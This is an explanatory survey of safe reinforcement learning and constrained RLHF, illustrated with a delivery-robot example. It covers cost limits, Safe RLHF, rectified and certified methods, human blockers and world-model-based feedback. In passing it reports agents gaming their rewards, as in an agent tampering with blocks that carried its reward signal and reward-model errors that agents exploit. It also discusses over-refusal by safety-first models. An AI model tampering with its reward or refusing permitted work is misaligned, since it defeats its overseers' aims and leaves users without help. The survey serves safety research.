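Subtracting a penalty for breaches from the reward would still let the agent benefit from a breach whenever the reward it gained exceeded the penalty, as the engineer's hand-written reward did. This method would be simpler, though, because training would continue to use a single number.

Suppose the delivery robot could learn either of two policies. The fast one earns a reward of 10 per trip and commits an average of 0.30 breaches by cutting people off. The careful one earns 7 and commits 0.02. With a penalty of 5 per breach, the fast policy scores $10 - 5 \times 0.30 = 8.5$ and the careful one $7 - 5 \times 0.02 = 6.9$, so training favours the fast one. The careful policy scores higher only if the penalty is above $3/0.28$, or about 10.7. The operator could set it to 11. But if customers then start tipping for speed and the fast policy's reward rises to 11, the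 operator has to notice the change and raise the penalty above 14.3 to keep training in favour of the careful policy.

A reward model fitted to raters' overall comparisons also sets how much progress toward a goal can make up for breaking a prohibition, although nobody chose that amount. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) write that language models that put safety first may refuse too many requests, while those trained mainly to be helpful may give unsafe answers.

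A constrained Markov decision process keeps reward and cost apart. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, define it as an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with one or more cost functions added, each with its own limit. For a single cost, the problem is

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le d,$$

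where $c_t$ is the cost of step $t$ and $d$ is the limit. If the operator sets $d$ at 0.05 breaches per trip, the robot cannot use the fast policy on every trip, however much it earns.

Standard training algorithms maximise one number, so engineers turn the constraint back into a penalty, but let its weight change during training. The weight, $\lambda$, is called a Lagrange multiplier. Writing $J_R$ and $J_C$ for the expected total reward and cost, the algorithm maximises $J_R - \lambda (J_C - d)$ and after each round updates the weight,

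$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\{0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_C - d)\},$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. The penalty rises while the cost is over the limit and falls when it is under.

Take $\eta = 10$ and start from $\lambda = 0$. The fast policy is 0.25 over the limit, so each round with it adds 2.5 to the penalty. After five rounds the penalty is 12.5 and the careful policy takes over. That policy is 0.03 under the limit, so the penalty now falls by 0.3 a round until it drops below 10.7, when the fast policy comes back for a round and pushes it up again. In the long run the robot uses the fast policy on about 11 per cent of trips. This is as much as the limit permits, since

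$$0.107 \times 0.30 + 0.893 \times 0.02 \approx 0.05.$$

So the operator no longer has to guess the right penalty, and higher tips would raise the penalty. But the robot still cuts people off to save time on about 3 trips in 100, because the constraint limits only the average.

A neural network changes gradually, so its swings would be gentler than these, but the guarantees for the multiplier method still apply to an average over training. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) objects that such guarantees are little help with a large model, because developers can't average the parameters of all the policies that training passes through. They have to deploy one of them, and in the robot's case it could be the fast one. According to *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), earlier analyses of this kind of training don't explicitly guarantee that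 each policy along the way is safe.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* replaces the multiplier with a fixed-weight penalty on the excess cost, $\max\{J_C - d, 0\}$, which is zero whenever the average cost is within the limit. For the robot, any weight above 10.7 would be enough, and nothing would make the penalty cycle. But the best policy would still be fast on 11 per cent of trips, because the limit still applies to the average cost.

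### Two questions for the rater

Safe RLHF, which Dai, Pan and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies constrained training to language models. The reward measures how helpful an answer is, and the cost measures how harmful it is. Raters compare two answers to the same prompt and mark which is more helpful and, separately, which is more harmful. They also label each answer safe or unsafe. If the prompt asks how to get through a neighbour's locked door, the answer with clearer instructions is probably both more helpful and more harmful. If raters could only mark which answer was better overall, they would have to weigh help against harm themselves. Peng, Guo and colleagues warn in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) that the raters' subjective biases may then enter the data.

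The helpfulness comparisons train an ordinary reward model with the Bradley-Terry formula. The cost model uses the harmfulness comparisons together with the safe and unsafe labels. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) writes out its loss, which for one pair of answers is

$$-\log \sigma\big(c(y_h) - c(y_l)\big) \;-\; \log \sigma\big(s_h\, c(y_h)\big) \;-\; \log \sigma\big(s_l\, c(y_l)\big).$$

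Here $y_h$ is the more harmful answer and $y_l$ the less harmful one, $c$ is the cost, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$. The label $s$ is 1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one.

The last two terms set the zero point, which comparisons alone do not determine. Peng and colleagues explain a safety label as a comparison with an imaginary borderline answer whose cost is zero. An unsafe answer is worse than the borderline one, so its cost should be positive, while a safe answer's cost should be negative.

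The same loss would work for the robot. Suppose the cost model gives 0.5 to the clip in which the robot passes the old man at five centimetres and −0.5 to the clip in which it passes him at ten. This order is right, and the comparison term is 0.31. But the rater has marked both clips unsafe, and her two labels add 0.47 and 0.97, for a total loss of 1.76. Adding 2 to both costs leaves the comparison term at 0.31 and reduces the total to 0.59. Training will therefore move both costs above zero, which comparisons alone could not do.

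Dai and colleagues then trained the language model to maximise the reward, minus the usual penalty for drift, while keeping the average cost at or below zero. A multiplier enforced this limit. They ran the whole cycle three times, each time collecting labels on the newest model's answers so that the reward and cost models would stay accurate as the language model changed.

Peng and colleagues later tested a model that Dai and colleagues had released. Its starting point, a small 2023 model called Alpaca-7B, gave safe answers to 44 per cent of the test prompts, as judged by Safe RLHF's own cost model. After Safe RLHF, the figure rose to 91 per cent, though the average helpfulness score fell slightly. On a different set of prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge, the share of safe answers rose only from 24 to 51 per cent. Because both the prompts and the judge differed, the gap doesn't measure the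 cost model's errors, but it is a reason not to rely on scores from the same model that was used in training.

The models are now dated, but researchers still use the design. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a new algorithm on Safe RLHF's objective, using public reward and cost models from the same project. Others have tried to reduce the computing resources the method needs. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) identifies the memory and computation needed to train a reward model, a cost model and a policy as a drawback. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes one alternative, SafeDPO, which solves the constrained problem with DPO-style supervised learning. The paper's own method leaves the language model's weights unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while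 the model generates an answer.

### An average or every case

For some norms, an allowance for violations is reasonable. Pedestrians obstruct one another all the time, and nobody expects a robot never to be in the way. But most people would be appalled by an allowance for knocking over elderly people.

A norm without exceptions can forbid a robot from choosing to cut somebody off to save time without requiring that harm never happen. Even the careful policy commits 0.02 breaches per trip, perhaps because people sometimes step backwards into its path, and only a robot that stays in the depot can get to zero. The average limit allows the robot to cut somebody off by choice on about 3 per cent of trips. It also doesn't restrict where the breaches happen. The policy that earns the most reward will use its allowance where a breach saves the most time, probably on the narrowest pavements, so a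 few streets could get nearly all of them.

Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez set out several forms that a limit can take, including these:

| Limit on | Formula | Example for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| The average total | $\mathbb{E}[\sum_t c_t] \le d$ | On average, at most 5 breaches per 100 trips |
| The chance of a bad total | $P(\sum_t c_t > \eta) \le \epsilon$ | At most 1 trip in 100 with more than two breaches |
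| Every step | $c_t \le \epsilon$ for all $t$ | Never within half a metre of a person |

(Here $\eta$ is a threshold for the total, not the step size above.)

Averaging learned costs has another weakness, because a very safe answer has a large negative cost that can offset the cost of a harmful one. Peng and colleagues call this "safety compensation". If a model's answers to two prompts have costs of −10 and 5, the average is −2.5 and the model passes, although the second answer is unsafe. The Safe RLHF model they tested had an average cost of −12.5, far below the limit, but the cost model used to score the answers classified 9 per cent of them as unsafe.

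Most methods limit the average cost of answers, rather than requiring every answer to have a cost of at most zero, for two reasons. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* calls the stricter requirement hard to solve with neural networks, since it covers every possible response, and *Certifiable Safe RLHF* warns that training against the single worst case is brittle.

Peng and colleagues' rectified policy optimisation comes closer to setting a limit on every case. It replaces each cost $C$ with $\max\{C, 0\}$ before averaging, so safe answers count as zero and can't offset unsafe ones. The two answers above now average 2.5 and fail. Training scores every answer for helpfulness and also penalises unsafe ones for their cost. The penalty's weight rises with the average rectified cost and never falls.

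If every breach by the robot counted as an excess and the step size were again 10, four rounds on the fast policy would raise the weight from 0 to 12. The robot would then switch to the careful policy and never return to the fast one, because there would be no unused allowance to bring the weight back down. But even the careful policy would add 0.2 a round, and once the weight passed 350, the best policy would be to stay in the depot and deliver nothing. Peng and colleagues put a ceiling on the weight. A low enough ceiling prevents this sort of paralysis, but with any ceiling, a large enough gain could again outweigh the penalty for a breach.

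In one experiment, Peng and colleagues started with a model whose average cost was already below zero, although nearly half its answers were unsafe. Training under the average limit made it no safer, while the rectified method reduced the number of unsafe answers. In their main comparison, which used Alpaca-7B, the cost model rated 96 per cent of answers safe after training with the rectified method and 91 per cent after Safe RLHF. GPT-4 rated 72 and 51 per cent safe. With a newer small model, Llama 3.2-3B, the rectified method and Safe RLHF scored 91 and 77 per cent by the cost model's ratings, and 69 and 46 per cent by GPT-4's. Average helpfulness rose slightly in both cases. The cost model's ratings overstate safety because the method trained against that model. GPT-4's ratings are more independent, and they still classed more than a quarter of the answers as unsafe, so the method improves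 on the average limit but is far from enforcing a norm without exceptions.

### Testing before release

All these methods estimate cost from a sample, and a policy can look safe by luck. Chittepu and colleagues deal with this by testing the finished model on data held back from training. They split the prompts into two sets and train a candidate model on one, under a deliberately pessimistic limit: the average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation must stay below the threshold. They then run the candidate on the other set and compute an upper bound on its average cost,

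$$U = \bar{C} + t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{m}},$$

where $\bar{C}$ is the average cost over $m$ test answers, $s$ is their standard deviation and $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution. If $U$ is above the limit, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model, and the developer might go back to an older one.

Suppose the robot's candidate policy makes 1,000 test trips and commits a breach on 40 of them. The average breach rate is 0.04, and the upper bound at 90 per cent confidence is 0.048. This is below the limit of 0.05, so the policy passes. With four breaches in 100 trips, the average is the same but the upper bound is 0.065, so the policy fails because there is too little evidence that it meets the limit.

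Chittepu and colleagues prove that, under standard statistical assumptions, the chance of returning a model that breaks the limit is no higher than a figure the user chooses. With that figure set at 10 per cent, the method returned no unsafe models in 30 trials, but a method with a true failure rate of exactly 10 per cent would do the same about one time in 24. Every candidate also passed its safety test, so the trials did not show the method rejecting an unsafe one. In single runs at several stricter limits, the new method met every limit, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest.

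The guarantee covers only the average cost, so a model can pass and still give some terrible answers. It also assumes that users will send the same kinds of prompts as those in the test, and Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that people may rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection. They also trained their cost model on comparisons alone, leaving out Safe RLHF's terms for safe and unsafe labels, which they think artificially inflate the costs of harmful answers. But those terms make zero the boundary between safe and unsafe answers. Without them, the test can certify that the average cost is below zero, but no rater has judged that an answer with a cost of zero is acceptable.

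Other researchers set limits on rare, severe outcomes. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) proposes chance constraints, the middle row of the table above, for language models. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) compare the new model's whole distribution of costs with that of a reference model. Ideally, the new model would be no more likely than the reference to exceed any given level of harm. They report less harmful answers than Safe RLHF's, with competitive helpfulness.

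The condition used in training is looser, however. It compares the two models' costs in order from lowest to highest and adds up the gaps wherever the new model's cost is lower, without subtracting anything where it is higher. A model could therefore satisfy the condition by improving ordinary answers a lot while making the worst ones worse. The method allows more weight to be given to the high-cost end, which reduces this risk. The standard is also relative, so if the reference robot routinely barges through crowds, a robot that barges a little less will pass.

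### When the order is right but the average is wrong

How well a cost limit prevents harm depends on how accurate the cost model is. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) shows that a model fitted to comparisons can rank behaviour correctly and still underestimate its average cost, because it understates rare, severe harm.

Harm on the pavement is likely to be lopsided. Most trips cause little trouble, but a robot that hits someone may end up stuck in a crowd, blocking and bumping other people. Li and colleagues call this a cascading effect, and it gives the distribution of costs a long right tail. Suppose the robot's cost is the number of seconds per trip that it spends obstructing or touching people, and the operator allows an average of 5. A rater marks a trip unsafe if it goes over 5 seconds. The costs in 100 trips might look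 like this:

| Trips | Seconds | True excess over the limit | Excess learned from comparisons and labels | With a dead zone of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 2 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| 15 | 8 | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| 5 | 60 | 55 | 6 | 15 |
| Average | 5.8 | 0.8 | −1.65 | 0.15 |

The learned costs in the fourth column rank every pair of trips correctly and give every trip the correct sign, so the cost model is perfect by the usual test of accuracy. But it puts the average cost 1.65 below the limit, when the true average is 0.8 above it. As a result, the multiplier falls and the robot takes more risks.

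More data of the same kind would hardly help, because the rater said only which trip was worse, not by how much. With learned costs of 3 and 6, the model already assigns a 95 per cent probability to the rater calling the 60-second trip worse than the 8-second one. Raising the 6 to 55 would reduce the loss for that comparison by only 0.05.

Li and colleagues' remedy is a "dead zone". For a trip with learned cost $\hat C$, they change the label part of the loss to

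$$-\log \sigma(-\hat C) \;\text{ if the trip is safe}, \qquad -\log \sigma(\hat C - \delta) \;\text{ if it is unsafe}.$$

With $\delta = 0$, this loss is the same as the corresponding terms in Safe RLHF. With a positive $\delta$, an unsafe trip's cost has to be well above $\delta$ before its loss becomes small. For an unsafe trip with a cost of 3, the gradient pushing the cost up has a strength of about 0.05 when $\delta = 0$ and nearly 1 when $\delta = 9$. Li and colleagues prove that, for the label loss alone, a positive $\delta$ raises the learned cost of every unsafe trip and so makes high costs more common in the learned distribution.

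The last column of the table shows the effect of raising the cost of every unsafe trip by the full 9. The average is now above zero, so the breach of the limit is visible. But the model overstates the cost of the 15 mild cases, while the five severe ones are still at 15 instead of 55. An agent trained on these costs would have good reason to avoid unsafe trips, but far too little reason to prefer an 8-second obstruction to a 60-second one.

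Li and colleagues tested the method on six simulated robot tasks. Three involve running without exceeding a speed limit, and the other three involve moving around obstacles. They compared it with an agent that knew the true costs and with one that used a Safe RLHF-style cost model without the dead zone. Each cell gives the true cost and then the return, averaged over five runs:

| Task (limit) | True costs known | Without dead zone | With dead zone |
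|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (5) | 4.82 / 2,619 | 5.58 / 2,494 | 4.66 / 2,367 |
| Walker2d (5) | 4.88 / 3,057 | 4.91 / 2,807 | 4.62 / 2,659 |
| Humanoid (5) | 5.03 / 5,876 | 5.89 / 5,948 | 4.85 / 5,247 |
| Goal (20) | 20.70 / 23.50 | 26.97 / 24.26 | 18.50 / 23.41 |
| Push (35) | 36.17 / 4.77 | 41.85 / 4.09 | 34.86 / 3.20 |
| Button (40) | 38.25 / 8.96 | 50.78 / 9.01 | 37.51 / 8.73 |

Without the dead zone, the average cost was over the limit in five of the six tasks, by up to 35 per cent. With it, the average was within the limit in all six, but the return was always lower. In Push, the return was a third below that of the agent that knew the true costs. Some individual runs almost certainly still went over the limit. In Push, for example, the average cost was only 0.14 under it, and the spread between runs was about 3.

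The Button task is the best evidence for Li and colleagues' diagnosis. On this task, the plain cost model predicted the labels slightly more accurately than theirs (82 per cent against 80), and its agent appeared to be just within the learned limit, but the agent's true cost was 27 per cent over. A developer who compared the two cost models only on accuracy would have picked the more dangerous one.

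The method also stayed within the limit in two simulated driving tasks, while the plain model did not. Li and colleagues then tried it on a small language model, using human labels from the Safe RLHF project. With another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, as the judge, it won 82 per cent of comparisons on harmlessness, against 77 per cent for Safe RLHF, but they describe this experiment as preliminary.

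Li and colleagues tried setting a stricter limit in the Goal task. This lowered the true cost, but with a worse balance between cost and return than their own method. They add that in practice the true limit exists only in the raters' heads, so nobody would know how much stricter to be. The same objection applies to the dead zone. They found that $\delta = 1$ worked better than 0.1 or 2 by comparing the learned costs with the true ones, which an operator on a real street would not have.

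They do adjust $\delta$ during training so that the share of trips the model predicts to be unsafe matches the share labelled unsafe. In the pavement example both shares are 20 per cent from the start, so the adjustment would change nothing, even though the estimates for the severe trips are wrong by a factor of nine. The adjustment corrects errors in how often harm happens, but not in how bad it is. To correct those, raters would have to grade severity, or at least mark some breaches as far worse than others.

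In the robot and driving tasks, a program that read the true costs took the place of human raters and answered 20,000 queries without a mistake. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes noise-free feedback. People would also find the safety labels hard to give. In the Goal task, an episode counts as safe if its total cost is at most 20, with each collision adding one. A person watching 1,000 steps would struggle to tell 20 collisions from 21, and might well consider five collisions unsafe. Human raters would use a different threshold, and it would vary from rater to rater.

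The training data also had to include examples of harm. Li and colleagues took 18,000 of their queries from the recorded behaviour of another agent in a simulator, where its collisions hurt nobody. On a real pavement, a robot would spend a minute pushing into people on each of the 5% of trips that could teach the cost model about severe harm.

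## Collecting human judgement without letting the agent cause harm

Raters can't judge harm that they never see, and training can't discourage an act until it has gone wrong at least once. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car that must drive off a cliff to learn not to. This is acceptable in a video game, but a delivery robot that learned to avoid pushchairs this way would have to hit some first.

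Safe exploration is the problem of learning without committing harmful acts along the way. One approach is to have a person watch the agent and stop each harmful act just before it happens, and another is to confine the harm to a simulator and ask people to judge it there. Both take a lot of human time, and some recent work tries to get more out of that time by asking people to give reasons for their judgements.

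### A person at the brake

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person oversee game-playing agents. The person saw each action before it took effect and either allowed it or replaced it with a safe one. When an action was replaced, the agent also received a penalty. The software recorded every proposed action and whether the person had blocked it, and the researchers trained a classifier, the "Blocker", on these records to make the same decisions. Once the Blocker did well on records held back from its training, it permanently replaced the person.

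The overseer blocked only catastrophic actions, those she would not accept under any circumstances, even at the very start of training. For example, a car learning to drive could be allowed to go too slowly, but not to hit a pedestrian. The overseer's decisions defined what counted as a catastrophe, so no definition was needed in advance. Letting a catastrophe through is much worse than blocking a harmless action, so the researchers could start with a very low threshold for blocking. A threshold that stays too low can stop an agent from doing its task, as when a delivery robot stands still whenever anyone is in sight, so they could raise it until the agent was able to learn the game.

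The researchers tried this on three Atari games and treated one outcome in each as a catastrophe. The catastrophes were moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. A researcher watched each agent for the first 4.5 hours, with the game slowed down to give them time to react. The Blocker then oversaw 12 to 24 hours of training at normal speed.

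Agents without oversight caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. With oversight, the agents learned Pong and Space Invaders well and caused none. In Road Runner, deaths fell from one every 200 frames to one every 10,000.

In Pong, the same Blocker also stopped every catastrophe when the researchers attached it to other agents, including one previously trained to seek out the forbidden zone. An operator might therefore be able to train one Blocker and reuse it for each new version of the robot's policy. Road Runner was harder because its catastrophes were more varied and because the game's scoring sometimes favours losing a life. This gave the agent a reason to keep trying to lose lives, and it eventually reached situations unlike the Blocker's training examples, where the Blocker failed to recognise the danger. An early version let through 0.002 deaths per frame, until the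 researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in its training labels. A robot rewarded for speed can also gain by cutting people off, so its Blocker would probably do worse in service than in a test on ordinary driving.

### Why penalties were not enough

Blocking is awkward to build, and a large penalty would be simpler. For comparison, Saunders and colleagues therefore tested agents that lost points for each catastrophe but were free to cause one once human oversight had ended. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the most an agent could score in an episode, so no score could make up for a catastrophe. These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than the unsupervised ones, but in all three games the rate levelled off without approaching zero.

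The researchers traced this in Pong to catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a neural network to lose what it has learned when it trains on new experience. An agent that has learned to avoid the forbidden zone stops visiting it, so its recent experience contains no examples of the penalty. Further training then overwrites what it learned, and the agent has to break the rule again to relearn it. Even after one agent had mastered Pong, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action kept fluctuating between one in a billion and 0.3.

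To check this explanation, the researchers measured how often an agent attempted a catastrophe under four conditions:

| | Agent still learning | Learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses actions with some randomness | 0.012 per episode | 0.003 per episode |
| Always takes the most probable action | 0.079 per episode | 0 |

Removing the randomness did not help the agent that was still learning, but switching off the learning reduced the rate in both cases. An operator could freeze the robot's policy before deploying it, so that it would forget nothing. But the robot would also learn nothing more, and it would still have had to commit the breaches it learned from.

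### The bill in human hours

A Blocker needs a certain number of examples of catastrophes, and somebody has to sit through all the harmless behaviour in between. Saunders and colleagues express the time required as

$$C = t \times \rho \times N,$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs for one observation, $\rho$ is the number of observations for each catastrophe, and $N$ is the number of catastrophes in the training data. In Pong, these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which comes to about 4.4 hours.

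The figure is low because an untrained agent constantly moved towards the forbidden zone. Once it had learned not to, $\rho$ rose to about 100,000. Collecting the same 120 examples from an agent that had already learned this would have taken 110 days of uninterrupted watching. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game of ledges and many rooms, an agent might need 100 million frames just to reach all the places where it could fall, and the researchers estimate that overseeing it would take at least a year.

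The delivery robot would be in this position from its first day, since no operator would put an untrained policy on a pavement. Suppose a reasonably competent robot tries something unacceptable once every ten hours. Collecting 120 examples would then take 1,200 hours. The robot would also need more kinds of examples than the Pong agent, whose catastrophe involved a single strip of the screen. Cutting someone off, blocking a kerb ramp and startling a guide dog look so different that each would need its own examples.

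Human reaction time sets another limit. The researchers could slow Pong down to give the overseer time to react, which isn't possible when a toddler runs in front of a robot. They also chose only catastrophes that the right action can avert at the last moment, such as braking in front of a pushchair. A robot that has already driven into a packed underpass may have no good action left, so an overseer would have to see the trouble coming much earlier.

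### Fewer interruptions, and more from each one

An overseer would not need to watch constantly if the agent knew when to ask for help. *PARENTING* (Frye and Feige, 2019) bases its algorithm on this idea. In surroundings where it has asked for guidance $f$ times before, the agent pauses to ask again with probability $p^f$. It always asks in a completely new place, because $p^0 = 1$. After ten earlier questions, it asks about one time in a thousand if $p = 0.5$, and nine times in ten if $p = 0.99$. Each time it asks, the agent offers the overseer, or "parent", two possible actions, and the parent can reject both. The parent also compares recorded clips of past behaviour. These clips grow longer as training goes on, so that the agent can learn strategies whose benefit appears only after several moves.

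Frye and Feige report that the method solved the safety problems they tested, including unsafe exploration. But they tested it in small grid mazes, with a program that had perfect judgement playing the parent. In a maze, a few neighbouring squares determine whether a place is new, whereas a real pavement can look familiar even when a child is about to run out from behind a parked van.

In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) instead try to learn more from each intervention. They worked with a driving simulator and simulated robot arms. While the agent drives, the software draws the path it would follow if it kept up its current action, so the person doesn't have to guess what the agent will do next. If the path ends in a crash or off the road, the person takes the controls for the next few steps.

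Early intervention has an odd drawback. It keeps the agent out of dangerous situations, so the agent gets no training on how to behave in them. Cai and colleagues fill the gap with an assumption: at each of the next $L$ predicted states, the person would also prefer her correction to the agent's action. One takeover thus produces a whole series of preferences. For each predicted state $\tilde s$, the loss is

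$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \pi(a_h \mid \tilde s) - \beta \log \pi(a_n \mid \tilde s)\big),$$

where $a_h$ is the person's action, $a_n$ is the agent's, and $\beta$ sets how strongly a difference in probability counts. This resembles the DPO loss without the starting policy. Suppose the delivery robot would drive straight on with probability 0.6 and steer left with probability 0.2, and the overseer steers left. With $\beta = 1$ the loss is 1.39, and it falls to 0.29 if training swaps the two probabilities. A second term trains the agent to copy what the person did while she had control.

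The assumption becomes less plausible the further ahead it is applied. Steering left is sensible two metres from an old man, but at half a metre the robot should stop. With a small $L$, the agent learns little about dangerous states, and with a large one it learns the wrong response to them. Cai and colleagues prove a bound on the agent's shortfall that includes both errors, so the best $L$ balances them.

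In tests with programmed experts and human participants, the method reached near-optimal performance with less monitoring and fewer demonstrations than earlier approaches. However, a person still has to watch throughout training. The person's feedback also trains the policy itself, and unlike the Atari agents, the policy has no separate Blocker to stop it after the person leaves. These experiments used a simulated car, so a missed takeover caused no real damage.

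### Judging behaviour that never happened

An agent can make mistakes in a simulator without causing harm, but most real settings don't come with a simulator, and a person still has to judge which simulated events are bad. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduces ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization), a method that learns both the simulator and the reward.

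The method starts with recordings of movement through the environment, without rewards attached. A neural network learns from these recordings to predict what follows from an action, and this learned simulator is called a world model. The software uses it to generate clips of events that never happened, and a person labels each step of a clip as good, neutral or unsafe. A reward model learns from the labels, and the software uses its predictions to generate new clips. The cycle repeats until the person is satisfied.

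To compose a clip $\tau$, the software maximises

$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau),$$

where $p(\tau)$ is how likely the world model considers the clip and $J$ measures how useful a label would be. Reddy and colleagues use four versions of $J$. It can favour clips on which several reward models disagree, clips unlike any that the person has labelled, clips with a very low predicted reward, or clips with a very high one. The low-reward clips supply examples of danger. The high-reward clips expose mistakes that an agent would otherwise exploit. For example, if the reward model wrongly gives a high score to racing through a school crossing, the software will compose a clip of exactly that, and the rater can mark it unsafe before any robot tries it. In the Atari experiments by Ibarz and colleagues, such tricks reached the raters only after an agent had discovered them.

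The weight $\lambda$ keeps the clips realistic. If it is too low, the rater may see a pedestrian dissolve into a wall and not know how to answer, but if it is too high, she sees only ordinary pavement.

After training, the agent chooses actions by model predictive control, so it doesn't need a policy of the usual kind. It tries out sequences of actions in the world model, picks the one with the highest predicted reward, carries out the first part, and plans again.

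In the most striking test, an agent had to cross a square to reach a goal while avoiding a trap. It trained in the corner furthest from the trap, then started the test in the trap's corner. Agents whose clips came from real movement had never been near the trap, so their reward models detected none of the unsafe positions, and they failed 75 per cent of the time. ReQueST's reward model detected all the unsafe positions, and its agent never entered one. The test demonstrates the idea cleanly, but the researchers designed it so that ordinary clips would miss the trap, and a program, rather than a person, supplied the labels. The world models also learned from random movement, which can itself be unsafe. Reddy and colleagues reply that one world model can serve many later tasks, and that safe demonstrations could replace random movement.

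Rahtz and colleagues tested that suggestion with people. Their agent saw a three-dimensional arena through a low-resolution camera and had to collect three apples without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent eight hours each exploring the arena, with instructions to cover it thoroughly and stay safe, and the world model learned from their 15,000 recordings. A contractor then spent ten hours watching 700 short simulated clips and drawing a curve with the mouse for each, which rated every moment from −1 (bad) to 1 (good). The clips came in two rounds, the first showing random behaviour and the second showing behaviour with very high or very low predicted reward.

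A standard reinforcement learning agent collected all three apples but, even in the best case, fell more than 900 times before it learned not to. ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls during training, depending on the size of the arena, and all of them were contractors' mistakes at the keyboard. The researchers hadn't tried very hard to prevent these mistakes. When they removed all recordings with falls and repeated the process, the finished agent was about as safe as before, so the world model did not need to include falls for people to teach the agent to avoid them.

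The finished agent collected two apples on average instead of three. The comparison also slightly favours ReQueST, because the standard agent's penalty for a fall was equal to the reward for only one apple. With penalties of five and ten, the standard agent failed to learn the task. In a second arena, the hazard was a pair of blocks that carried the agent's reward signal. The standard agent learned to tamper with them and barely did the task, while ReQueST was the only method that succeeded at it.

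Using this method to train a robot for pavements raises several problems. Planning 15 seconds of play took about 15 minutes on 50 machines, though faster hardware could presumably shorten this. More fundamentally, the method relies partly on near misses, which the rater marks down so that the agent keeps its distance. Rahtz and colleagues point out that some harms come without a near miss, as when a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor opens its gripper. Pedestrians also react to the robot, unlike the edge of an arena. Saunders and colleagues argued in 2017 that simulating people accurately is infeasible for many tasks, and that safety matters most in tasks involving people. World models have improved greatly since then, but a frightened pedestrian's response to a robot is still much harder to predict than the position of a wall.

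### Asking for the reason

With ReQueST, the rater has to wait while the software composes each clip, and an unsafe moment is treated as just another low reward. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems with DROPJ, a four-step method tested on a car-racing video game.

First, a world model learns from recordings of the real environment, here 600 drives that were mostly safe but included some deliberate mistakes. Then a person drives inside the world model for a few minutes, occasionally going off the road on purpose. Because she understands the task, she produces useful examples much faster than an optimiser can find them. Next, she judges pairs of short clips from these simulated drives, and a reward model learns from her answers. Finally, the car drives in the real game using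 model predictive control.

The reasons come in at the third step. The software asks whether each clip is safe, and it asks for a preference only if both are. The answers determine the label $\mu$, which is the probability of preferring the first clip that the reward model should learn to predict:

| First clip | Second clip | Preference | Label $\mu$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | not asked | 1 |
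| Safe | Safe | First | 0.75 |
| Safe | Safe | Neither | 0.5 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | not asked | 0.5 |

Suppose the delivery robot makes two polite deliveries and the rater prefers the quicker one. The label is 0.75. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the loss is lowest when the gap between the clips' scores is

$$S_1 - S_2 = \log \frac{\mu}{1 - \mu} = \log 3 \approx 1.1,$$

and beyond that, training pulls the scores back together. If the rater instead prefers a clip because the robot in the other one squeezes past a pushchair, the label is 1, and no finite gap is large enough. Starting from equal scores, the push to separate the clips is 0.5 instead of 0.25. When the gap reaches 1.1, the push for the ordinary preference has dropped to zero, but the push for the safety reason is still 0.25.

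Kazantzidis and colleagues present a version of this argument as a proof that the reward model will put safety first, but it proves less than that. Safety reasons affect the scores more strongly, but the model still combines everything into a single reward, in which a large enough gain can outweigh a safety breach. Two unsafe clips also get the same label as an ordinary tie, so the label doesn't record that both are bad. Raters also have no answer that distinguishes brushing someone's sleeve from knocking him over.

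DROPJ took much less of the person's time than ReQueST. For ReQueST's best model, she spent 102 minutes labelling and 242 minutes waiting for the computer to compose clips. With DROPJ, she drove in the simulator for 5 minutes and answered 500 questions in 66 minutes. Giving reasons added little time, with each question taking 7.9 seconds compared with 7.4 for plain preferences with ties. An agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning in the real game spent about 50,000 steps on the grass while it learned, whereas the agents trained in the world model spent none.

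Reasons also made the finished car safer but slower. It slowed down for bends and left the road significantly less often than cars trained on preferences alone (p = 0.004 without ties and 0.02 with them). But it scored lower for covering the track than the car trained on preferences with ties (p = 0.006). Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest the faster car for a race and the careful one for a city centre. Driving by hand to produce the clips had a less certain effect on performance. Compared with using ReQueST's clips and the same kind of labels, it raised the score only marginally (p = 0.06) and didn't reduce time on the grass.

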